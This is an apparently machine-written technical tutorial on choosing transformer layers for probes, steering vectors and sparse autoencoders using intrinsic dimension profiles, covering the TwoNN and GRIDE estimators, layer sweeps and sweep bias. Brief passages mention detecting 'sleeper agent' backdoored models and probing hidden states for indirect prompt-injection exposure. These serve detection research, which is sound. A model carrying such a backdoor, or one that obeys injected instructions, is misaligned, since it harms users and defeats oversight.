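# Using intrinsic dimension profiles to choose layers for probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

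## Layers, interpretability tools and intrinsic dimension

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a sequence of layers, from about a dozen to more than a hundred. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks. They have tools for reading information out of a layer, changing the model's behaviour at a layer, and breaking a layer's contents into parts. They have to choose a layer before using any of these tools, and a good tool can look useless at the wrong layer. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's contents vary, and researchers can estimate it at every layer without labelled data. It rises and falls with depth in a fairly regular way, and some researchers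 have suggested that the resulting curve could guide the choice of layer.

### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads the current vector, computes a result from it and adds that result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only by writing to it and reading from it.

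Each layer has two components. An attention module moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then reworks the vector at each position separately. In the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues use in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

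where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention module has added its share. (The formula leaves out some normalisation steps.) Unrolled down to the bottom of the stack, it makes $h_\ell$ equal to the original token vector plus everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have written.

Only vectors of the same length can be added, so the stream has the same width at every layer. That width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The choice of layer therefore looks open, because a tool built for vectors of 4,096 numbers fits every layer of a model with that width, and the format doesn't show which layers are better.

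A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading information and writing its negative. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers on every layer of five open models, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Sentence length was easy to recover from the lower layers and harder to recover from the higher ones. Accuracy at detecting whether a sentence was well formed or made sense rose with depth and levelled off only some way up.

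Representations also change at an uneven pace across layers. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained on protein sequences and on images, and measured how many of each data point's nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer to the next. In the protein models, only about half stayed the same at each step through the first 40% of the layers. After that, more than 90% did in the larger models. To compare models of different sizes, they plotted results against relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 8 of 32 is at 0.25.

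### Three tools and what each needs from a layer

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the representations at one layer. For example, a researcher might train one to predict whether a film review is favourable from the vector at the end of the review. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a prediction. A probe needs labelled examples for training and a layer from which the property can be read. For a linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's entries must be enough to predict the property.

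Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed by reading information that the rest of the model never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing, or by reading another feature that is correlated with the property. This may not matter if the goal is only detection. They describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance), although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

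A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to the stream while the model runs to change its behaviour. One well-known example makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests. To compute the vector $v$, researchers usually take the average representation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted behaviour. They then replace $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

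A steering vector works only if later layers respond to the change it makes. Adding one at layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 20 as they were, so only the layers after that can turn the altered vector into altered behaviour. A property may be easy to read at layer 28, yet steering it there may work poorly if the model has already acted on it by layer 20. Comparing layers is harder because the effect also depends on the size of $\alpha$, and because one vector can disturb several features at once. The refusal work chose its layer by searching over layers and token positions and keeping the vector that performed best.

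A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Given a French sentence about a dog, a successful one might return a direction for "written in French", another for "mentions a dog" and a handful more. It consists of an encoder, which turns the vector $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, and a decoder $D$, which rebuilds the vector from them. In the standard version, training minimises

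$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. The dictionary is larger than the stream to account for superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this phenomenon. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more can share it with tolerable interference if few of them are active at a time. Dictionaries for middle layers are commonly four to eight times the width of the stream, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000 directions for that model.

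A sparse autoencoder needs representations that split into a small number of meaningful parts. It needs no labels, but each layer requires its own training run. In a table they call heuristic, Barez and colleagues list the middle layers as having the richest feature structure and as the most studied, and these two entries may not be independent. It is also hard to measure how meaningful the parts are. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Any claim that one layer is best for a sparse autoencoder therefore depends heavily on how quality is measured.

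A layer that suits one of these tools can be a poor choice for another, even within the same model. A probe can read information that the model no longer uses, but that information is useless for steering. A layer might also represent one property in a form that is easy to read, while the rest of its contents are hard for a sparse autoencoder to decompose. A rule that finds good probe layers therefore needs separate tests for steering vectors and sparse autoencoders.

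### Intrinsic dimension

Valeriani and colleagues define intrinsic dimension as the minimum number of coordinates that specify a data point approximately without loss of information. For example, a sheet of paper bent into an S and hung in a room has intrinsic dimension two. Any point on the sheet has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers, the distances along and across the sheet, are enough to locate it. A method that fits only straight axes, such as principal component analysis, would count three dimensions because the bent sheet extends in all three directions.

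A language model's residual stream is a space with one dimension for each number in its vector, and each text can be represented as a point in that space. Cheng and colleagues ran batches of 10,000 snippets, each 20 tokens long, through the model. They kept the last token's vector at every layer because only that vector can draw on the whole snippet. Each batch therefore gives one cloud of 10,000 points per layer. An estimator then infers each cloud's intrinsic dimension from the distances between near neighbours. The estimates across layers form the model's dimension profile.

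Intrinsic dimension is small compared with the width of the model. In the five models of Cheng and colleagues, it is on the order of ten, while the width is 4,096. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of about 19 to 22 for six smaller models with widths from 768 to 2,048, which is 1 to 3% of the available dimensions. These peaks hardly changed as the width more than doubled. The peak does vary with the input. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the highest peaks for passages of 100 words and much lower ones for sentences of around ten words.

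A sparse autoencoder can have a dictionary of 30,000 directions at a layer whose intrinsic dimension is 20, because the two numbers count different things. If many sheets of paper were scattered through a room at all angles, they would be two-dimensional near any one point but would together extend in all three dimensions. Similarly, intrinsic dimension describes the activations near a point, while a sparse autoencoder has to represent all of the layer's activations. The definitions don't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder will decompose a layer with a high or low intrinsic dimension well.

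Intrinsic dimension estimates depend on the texts as well as the model, so a profile describes a model on a particular sample of text. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared texts ending in a noun with texts ending in a preposition and found that the noun texts had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. When they gave both groups the same number of distinct final words, 25 each with 400 examples per word, the order reversed.

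A more fundamental caution comes from Schulte and Rügamer (2026), who prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a map cannot raise the dimension of the data if it stretches distances only by a bounded factor. The layers of most neural networks are maps of this kind, so the true dimension can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of every model they examined, and they conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. The curve instead closely resembles a measure of how evenly the variation in the data spreads over the straight-line directions of the space. This is less of a problem for choosing a layer, because a selection rule only needs the curve to turn at useful layers, and the curve's shape recurs across models.

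### The usual shape of the profile

The estimated intrinsic dimension rises from the first layers to a peak in the early or middle layers, then falls. There is often a second, smaller peak near the end, though in OLMo-7B it is as high as the early one. In four of the five models that Cheng and colleagues examined, the onset of the main peak, where the high stretch begins, is at about layer 6 or 7 of 32, and the stretch is mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. Onsets therefore range from a relative depth of about 0.2 to just over 0.5 among models with the same number of layers.

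The peak seems to come from training and from the structure of language. Cheng and colleagues found no peak in untrained models. When they fed trained models the same texts with the words in random order, the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. Baroni and colleagues later found the peak in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including three that the earlier work had not covered.

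After the first peak, the curve may dip to a local minimum (a valley) or stay level for a while (a plateau). The clearest plateaus are in the protein models of Valeriani and colleagues, where the estimate climbs to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, drops to between 5 and 7, stays there for more than half of the layers and rises again at the end. Their larger image models have a valley at a relative depth of about 0.4 and a shallow second peak. Language models can have more complicated profiles. Llama-2-70B, the largest language model they tried, had three peaks and two valleys, so "the valley" is ambiguous as a rule for choosing a layer.

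The intrinsic dimension profile also depends on where in the layer it is measured. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated dimension across 28 open models on multiple-choice questions. The hump was clear in the MLP outputs and more gradual in the residual stream. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders most often work on the residual stream, so its more gradual curve is usually the relevant one.

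### From the profile to a layer

According to Barez and colleagues, the layer for a probe or steering vector is usually chosen by searching for the one that works best. A search requires labels for a probe, scored outputs for a steering vector, and many training runs for a sparse autoencoder. Computing a dimension profile requires only running the model once over some ordinary text and calculating distances. If the profile identified the right layer, most of the work of searching would be unnecessary.

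In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues proposed using the representations at the relative minimum after the first peak. Cheng and colleagues, working with language models, placed the important step at the peak itself and suggested using profiles to choose which layers to fine-tune. Both proposals assume that the best layers for many different purposes are near the same landmark on the curve. A profile is the same whatever the researcher wants to find or change, so either method would select the same layer for detecting sentiment as for steering refusal. A profile is worth computing only if its landmark is also a better guess than the middle layer, which can be chosen without any computation.

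## The usual practice of middle layers and layer sweeps

Most researchers choose a layer without looking at a dimension profile. Some take a layer near the middle and never test another. Others try a few evenly spaced layers, or run a full layer sweep, in which they try the tool at every layer and keep the layer that does best on validation data.

### Fixed layers, grids and sweeps

All three habits appear in hallucination detection, where a probe uses a model's representations to predict whether the answer the model has just given is false. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier groups chose the layer. Some fixed an intermediate layer, often the middle one. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell tried layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last in a 32-layer model, and in 2025 Orgad and colleagues tried every fifth layer from 1 to 31. Both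 groups got their best results from intermediate layers.

A grid can also be the first stage of a longer search. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first tested probes at every fifth layer to save computation and memory, then compared several kinds of probe and several choices of token at each of the five best layers.

Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) used a coarser grid in *CHRONOLENS*, a study of how the language of parliamentary speeches has changed since 1803. They needed one layer from each of four models, so they trained probes for grammatical and semantic properties in five languages at about 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth. They scored each layer by selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences minus the accuracy of the same probe trained on shuffled labels. The subtraction removes accuracy that a probe can reach without any real link between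 the representations and the labels.

| Model | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.248 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.273 | 0.002 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.277 | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.009 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 0.295 | 0.266 | 0.269 | 0.026 |

Of the three depths, the middle layer scored highest in two of the models and lowest in the other two. Always choosing the middle layer would have given a score 0.012 below the best of the three on average, compared with only 0.003 below for always choosing the layer at 25%. Four models are too few to recommend 25% as a general rule. The differences are small, though, so a better rule for choosing among these three depths would have improved the score only slightly.

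Choosing layers from an evenly spaced grid can miss a better layer. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The original *Activation Oracles* (2025) used activations from 25%, 50% and 75% depth. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) later swept across layers and found the best performance at layer 22 (62% depth), which scored 0.025 higher than layer 18 on the project's own benchmark. Using five neighbouring layers together raised the score by about another 0.025.

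*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a careful full sweep. The researchers tested all 32 layers with a mass-mean probe, which uses the direction between the average representations of the two classes and so needs no iterative training. They scored the probe at each layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data and kept the layer with the highest average score, choosing the earliest if there was a tie. They chose the layers for steering separately.

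The benefit of a full sweep over a grid depends on how quickly performance changes with depth. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) swept ten layers in three models. Above a relative depth of 3/8, AUROC differed by at most 0.04 between layers for any one model and concept, so almost any grid would have found a good layer there.

### Middle layers against the last layer

The last layer used to be the default source of general-purpose vectors from a language model. The best-known evidence against this default is in *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text, from every layer of several models. These included Pythia and Llama 3, which generate text from left to right, BERT, which reads a whole text at once, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. *Layer by Layer* scored each layer on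 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% in absolute terms, and the best layer was often near the middle.

This is better evidence for avoiding the last layer than for choosing the middle one. Any of a dozen or more intermediate layers can be the one that beats the last, so a fair test of the middle-layer rule fixes the middle layer in advance. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes such a test, with probes that predict whether a model needs an external tool to handle a request. The middle layer beat the last in four of six models and lost in two. The average AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.900 for the middle layer and 0.898 for the last. A probe that read all the layers at once beat both in every model and averaged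 0.936.

Skean and colleagues also tested five image models. In four, accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, did best at an intermediate layer. It is trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. They conclude that next-item prediction pushes the best representations towards the middle. That can't be the whole explanation, since BERT isn't trained on next-token prediction and its intermediate layers also beat its last.

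Newer work finds a smaller advantage, and the best layer's position varies much more. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) probed 25 text models, nearly all small by current standards, on 13 datasets. For encoders, the family that includes BERT, the best layer beat the last by an average of 3.0 points over 383 combinations of model, dataset and set-up. For models that generate text from left to right, the advantage was only 1.6 points according to the paper's figures, which cover only multiple-choice questions.

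The best depth also depended on how they turned a text into one vector. The best layer was early in 61% of runs when they averaged over all the tokens, and late in 67% when they used the special summary token at the start of an encoder's input. Bhatia and colleagues also averaged over tokens, which may partly explain why 25% depth did well in their models.

The best layer also depends on the property being probed. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a tool had just returned text containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The best layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. In four other models it was later still. The first three models belong to the same family, so even a relative depth that works for one model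 may not work for another in its family. The signal usually covered several neighbouring layers, so missing the best layer slightly matters less.

Very early layers also did well in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which covers two 12-layer models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. The best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of the eight combinations of model and type of bias. The paper's explanation is that the bias showed up in particular words, and information about individual words is strongest in early layers. The last layer was never the best, and the best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6.0 points. On an easier version of the task, the probes were almost perfect at every layer.

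The middle layer is a reasonable first guess in a text-generating model, mainly because it avoids both ends of the network. It is a worse guess for properties that depend on single words.

### How to score a chosen layer

Suppose that a rule picks layer $\hat\ell$ in a model with $L$ layers, and that $M(\ell)$ is the tool's performance at layer $\ell$ on test data. The layer with the highest $M$ is the oracle layer, so called because nobody knows it without testing them all. The regret of the choice is the performance lost by not picking it:

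$$\text{regret} = \max_{j} M(j) - M(\hat\ell)$$

Batra and colleagues report this quantity as the gap to the oracle, and also report the gain over the last layer, $M(\hat\ell) - M(L)$. If the best layer reaches 90%, the chosen layer 88% and the last layer 85%, the regret is 2 points and the gain is 3.

They also count how often a rule picks the best layer (Hit@1) and how often it picks one of the best three (Hit@3). Neither measure shows how much performance is lost when a rule doesn't pick the best layer. A rule can miss the top three nearly every time and lose only a tenth of a point if many layers perform almost equally well. It can also pick the third-best layer, which counts as a hit under Hit@3, and still lose a lot if one layer is much better than the rest.

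Hit@3 also depends on how many layers a model has. A randomly chosen layer is in the top three 9% of the time in a 32-layer model and 25% of the time in a 12-layer one. The last layer had a Hit@3 of 39% among the encoders that Batra and colleagues tested. Most of these have 12 layers, so 39% is well above chance, but it would be much further above chance in a 32-layer model.

Any selection rule should beat three baselines that need no computation to choose: the last layer, the middle layer and a random layer. The random layer's expected regret can be calculated without sampling, as the best score minus the average over all layers. The middle layer is usually the hardest baseline to beat. A rule that beats only the last layer may show only that the last layer is a poor choice, which researchers already knew. Of these baselines, the main comparison by Batra and colleagues includes only the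 last layer, so it can't establish whether a rule improves on ordinary practice.

### Why the winner of a sweep looks too good

A layer sweep picks the highest of many measured scores, and that score is likely to be inflated by luck. For example, a researcher might test a probe at each of a model's 32 layers on 1,600 examples, when every probe has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measurement then has a standard error of one percentage point. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will on average be 2.07 standard errors too high. The researcher will report about 82% accuracy for the best layer, but its probe will score about 80% on fresh examples.

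Errors at different layers are rarely independent, because the probes face the same test examples and neighbouring layers hold similar representations. If every pair of layers has errors with correlation $\rho$ and standard error $\sigma$, the expected excess becomes

$$2.07\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and the same one-point error, the winner looks only about 0.65 points too good.

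Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured the excess directly. They trained probes on 12 layers of each of 16 models to recover facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They split the words into three groups and chose the layer for each group using the other two. The highest score across layers was 0.1 to 1.9 points above the score from this procedure, depending on the task. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, choosing the layer on separate data from the data used to report results made little difference, and the chosen layer's score stayed within 0.006 of the best.

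The bias can be much larger. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models of the brain's electrical activity. Picking the layer by its test score instead of in a separate validation step raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine of the cases, it also reversed the comparison between the peak layer and the output layer.

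The remedy is to train the probes on one set of data, choose the layer on a second and report the result on a third. Dong and colleagues instead used scores on the evaluation data to choose the layers they report. They call that choice descriptive, and for real deployments they advise choosing the layer on a small, separate calibration set.

Sweep bias also distorts the comparison between a sweep and a label-free selector, a rule that picks a layer from the representations alone. In the example with 32 equal layers and independent errors, a selector's true regret would be zero whichever layer it picked, but its measured regret would be about two points because the oracle's score is also the highest of many noisy measurements. It is fairer to choose the sweep's layer on validation data and then score that layer and the selector's layer on the same untouched test set.

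Separate data help only if they resemble the texts on which the probe will run. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) covers probes for medical question answering in four styles of text, including textbook prose and clinical notes. When the researchers chose one layer using textbook prose alone, the average gap in AUROC between styles was 0.160. Choosing the best layer for each style reduced the gap to 0.095, and a single layer chosen using all four styles did about as well. A dimension profile won't remove this problem, since its shape also depends on the sample of text.

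### What a sweep costs for each tool

A probe sweep takes little compute once the labels exist. Running the model once over the examples produces the representations at every layer, which the researcher can store. For 10,000 examples, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, they take up about 2.6 gigabytes. The researcher then trains a small classifier for each layer. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Wang and colleagues trained and validated a small neural-network probe at each of the 32 layers in about 30 seconds total, and estimated the intrinsic dimension at all 32 in about 10 seconds.

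They motivate their search for a selection rule partly by the time needed to evaluate every layer, but saving 20 seconds is a weak argument for probes of this size. Doing without labels isn't much of an advantage either, because training the probe already requires labels, and a sweep only requires setting some of them aside. The argument for a label-free selector is stronger when labels are so scarce that the validation scores are mostly noise, because a sweep may then pick a poor layer. A rule that uses no labels at least avoids that source of error.

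Steering takes more compute because the researcher can't rely on stored activations and has to generate and score new text for each combination of layer and strength. A search over 32 layers and five strengths with 200 prompts requires 32,000 generated responses. The search can be worthwhile. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report vectors that researchers inject into them, and one model's accuracy was 38% at a common setting and 90% at a selected one. Layer and strength were chosen on two random seeds and tested on a third, which guards against sweep bias for steering too.

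Sparse autoencoders take the most compute to sweep, because each layer needs its own full training run. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a dictionary of 32,768 directions needs about 268 million weights in its encoder and decoder. A set for all 32 layers would have 8.6 billion weights, more than an 8-billion-parameter model. Unless someone has already published autoencoders for every layer, most groups will train only a few. If dimension profiles were a reliable way to choose the right layer, they would save far more work for autoencoders than for probes.

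Bhatia and colleagues used the probe scores in the table above to choose one layer per model, and trained their crosscoders there. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one shared dictionary for several languages or periods. Choosing the layer this way avoids repeated training, but it assumes that the layer where probes score highest is also the best one to decompose.

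## How to measure a dimension profile

Measuring a dimension profile takes five steps:

1. Choose the texts, how many to use, and which vector will represent each one. This is usually the last token's vector or an average over all the tokens.
2. Run the model and store that vector at every layer.
3. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's cloud of vectors.
4. Repeat the estimates with nearer and farther neighbours, and check that the curve keeps its shape.
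5. Repeat everything on separate samples of text, and mark the peak in each.

Several of the choices in these steps can move the peak or make it disappear.

### Texts and stored vectors

Cheng and colleagues' set-up is a sensible default, because later studies have reused much of it. They drew text from Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, code and papers). From each they took 50,000 different 20-token sequences, which could end mid-sentence. They divided these into five partitions of 10,000 and estimated a separate last-token profile for each partition. When they lengthened the sequences to 128 tokens for two of the models, the results were very similar.

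The sequences have to be different because a repeated text produces two identical vectors. The distance to the nearest neighbour is then zero, and the estimators below divide by that distance. This also rules out the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data with replacement, which repeats some vectors. Researchers should estimate error from separate samples instead.

Identical vectors also appear before the first layer, where a token's vector depends only on the token and sometimes its position. All 20-token texts that end in "the" therefore have the same last-token vector there. The profile should start after layer 1, and even then its first few values deserve little trust. Baroni and colleagues saw fluctuations in the earliest layers, which they said might be estimation noise.

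The last layer has a different problem because many models rescale their vectors once more after it, and software often returns the rescaled version. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots for this reason. The average length of the vectors there jumped in Llama and Mistral and dropped in Pythia. A spike or drop in the profile at the last layer alone is therefore weak evidence of a late peak.

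A simpler mistake is to misnumber the layers. Software often returns the token vectors from before the first layer as item 0, so item 12 is the output of the twelfth layer. Code that numbers layers from zero calls the twelfth layer "layer 11". A researcher who overlooks this will fit the tool one layer away from the one they chose using the profile.

### The TwoNN estimator

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours. The method works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4, the volume of a ball by 8, and the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball by $2^d$.

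Take one point, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to its first and second neighbours. Suppose that the density of points around it is even, at least as far out as the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it falls within the smaller radius $r_2/t$ is the ratio of the two volumes, which is $t^{-d}$. For the ratio $m = r_2/r_1$, this means that

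$$P(m > t) = t^{-d}, \qquad t \ge 1$$

This is a Pareto distribution with shape $d$. In a high-dimensional ball, nearly all the volume is close to the surface, so the first neighbour is usually almost as far away as the second and $m$ is close to 1.

The density of this distribution is $d\,m^{-(d+1)}$. Treating the ratios of $N$ points as independent gives the log-likelihood

$$N \ln d - (d+1)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln m_i$$

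Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln m_i}$$

For example, suppose five points have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.12 and 1.20. Their logarithms are about 0.020, 0.049, 0.077, 0.113 and 0.182, which add up to 0.441. The estimated dimension is 5 divided by 0.441, or about 11.3. Five points are too few for a reliable estimate, because the largest ratio contributes two fifths of the sum, and removing that point would raise the estimate to about 15.5.

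The estimate depends only on ratios of distances, so multiplying every vector at a layer by the same number leaves it unchanged. Vectors get longer with depth in language models, but this can't raise the estimate by itself. According to Schulte and Rügamer, the estimate rises in the early layers because the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If a point's two distances go from 10 and 11 to 20 and 21, its ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05. If every point changed this way, the estimated dimension would roughly double.

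### Sampling error and adjacent layers

The second derivative of the log-likelihood is $-N/d^2$, so if the ratios are independent, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Consider an invented profile:

| Layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 20.5 | 19 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 15 |

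With 10,000 texts, the standard error is about 0.2 for each estimate near the peak and about 0.3 for the difference between two of them. The estimate for layer 9 is only 0.5 higher than the one for layer 10, which is less than two standard errors. Making that difference equal to two standard errors would take about 14,000 texts. With 500 texts, the standard error of the difference rises to about 1.3, and any of layers 8 to 11 could be the true maximum.

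The steep part of the curve is much easier to locate. The estimated dimensions of layers 6 and 7 differ by 3, which is nearly three standard errors even with 500 texts. A rule based on the onset of the peak therefore needs less data than one based on its highest layer, provided the definition of the onset is stable.

The formula is only a guide, because the independence assumption fails in two ways. Nearby points share neighbours, so the error at a single layer can be larger than $d/\sqrt{N}$. Adjacent layers process the same texts, so their errors tend to rise and fall together, and the difference between them can be more reliable than the formula suggests. It is more practical to find the layer with the highest estimated dimension separately in each sample. If five samples give layers 9, 9, 10, 8 and 9, the choice can be no more precise than layers 8 to 10.

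This kind of error is small in published profiles from 10,000 texts. The error bars that Baroni and colleagues drew from five such samples are almost invisible. The larger risk is a systematic error, which repeated samples share because they use the same kind of text and settings.

Sample size can bias the estimated dimension. Longer texts generally have a higher estimated dimension, yet Baroni and colleagues found that one set of sentences averaging 13 words scored no higher than sentences of 8 words. They suspect this happened because the samples of longer sentences contained 2,176 sentences instead of 10,000. Profiles should therefore be compared using the same number of texts.

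Another systematic error is that TwoNN underestimates high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points at a time from balls of known dimension and found that the shortfall grew steeply with the true dimension. If the shortfall depended only on the true dimension, it would leave a peak at the same layer but flatten it, making the top harder to tell apart from its neighbours.

### GRIDE and the choice of scale

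The estimate also depends on the size of the neighbourhood used around each point. At distances shorter than its thickness, a sheet of paper is three-dimensional. Similarly, small random variations in the vectors can dominate the distances to the nearest neighbours and raise the estimate. A larger neighbourhood reduces this problem but introduces others, because the density may no longer be even and the surface may curve. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between robustness to noise and an even local density. TwoNN is at one extreme of this trade-off because it uses the smallest possible neighbourhood.

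One remedy is to apply TwoNN to a random subset of the points, which spreads the neighbours farther apart but discards data. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) proposes GRIDE, which keeps all the points and uses more distant neighbours. Cheng and colleagues used a version that divides the distance to a point's $2k$-th neighbour by the distance to its $k$-th, where $k$ is the scale. At a scale of 32, for example, it compares the distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours.

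The ball that reaches the $2k$-th neighbour has about twice the volume of the ball that reaches the $k$-th. The ratio of their radii is therefore close to $2^{1/d}$, which is about 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.035 in 20. The exact distribution is simplest to write for $v = \mu^{-d}$, the share of the larger ball's volume that the smaller ball fills, where $\mu$ is the farther distance divided by the nearer one. The density of $v$ is

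$$p(v) = \frac{v^{k-1}(1-v)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)}, \qquad 0 \le v \le 1$$

where $B(k,k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. At $k = 1$ every value of $v$ is equally likely, which gives TwoNN's Pareto distribution. For larger $k$ there is no simple expression for the best $d$, so software searches for it numerically. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows how to get a confidence interval from the curvature of the likelihood, just as for TwoNN.

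To choose the scale $k$, Cheng and colleagues estimated the dimension at $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, plotted the estimate against $k$ for several layers, and picked by eye a value in the range where the estimate was roughly level. They used one value for all the layers of a given model and text collection. On ordinary text, it was 32 for eight of the 15 combinations of model and collection, and between 16 and 128 for the rest. Halving or doubling it barely changed the estimates or the shape of the profile. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also uses a scale from the range where the estimate is roughly level.

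For choosing a layer, a stable peak position matters more than a stable curve height. A researcher should locate the peak at the chosen scale, at half that scale and at double. If the peak moves by more than a layer or two, the profile is too unstable to choose between the layers it moves across. Papers also define $k$ differently. Osman and colleagues use $k$ for the rank of the farther of the two neighbours, so their $k = 64$ is the same setting as $k = 32$ in Cheng and colleagues.

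### Repeated final words

The effect of scale also depends on vocabulary, because vectors for the same final word tend to cluster together even when the earlier text differs. Osman and colleagues found that the estimate describes how one word's vector varies with context when a point's neighbours come from its own cluster, and how different words are arranged when they come from outside it.

They worked out where the change happens. If $N$ texts are divided equally among $n$ final words, each word has $N/n$ texts. The change begins when the rank of the farther neighbour reaches $N/n$, because a point has only $N/n - 1$ companions in its cluster. It is complete when the rank of the nearer neighbour does too. With 10,000 texts and the 32nd and 64th neighbours, the change runs from about 156 to 312 distinct final words. The change began where they predicted at every scale they tried and in all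 eight of their models, which had up to 12 billion parameters.

A sample in this transition can produce a false second peak. The clusters hold together in the early and middle layers and loosen in the late layers, so the estimate switches from measuring one thing to measuring the other partway through the network. In Qwen3-8B, this appeared as a sharp late peak that was absent from samples with far fewer or far more distinct words. The central peak appeared in both of those kinds of sample and at all six scales.

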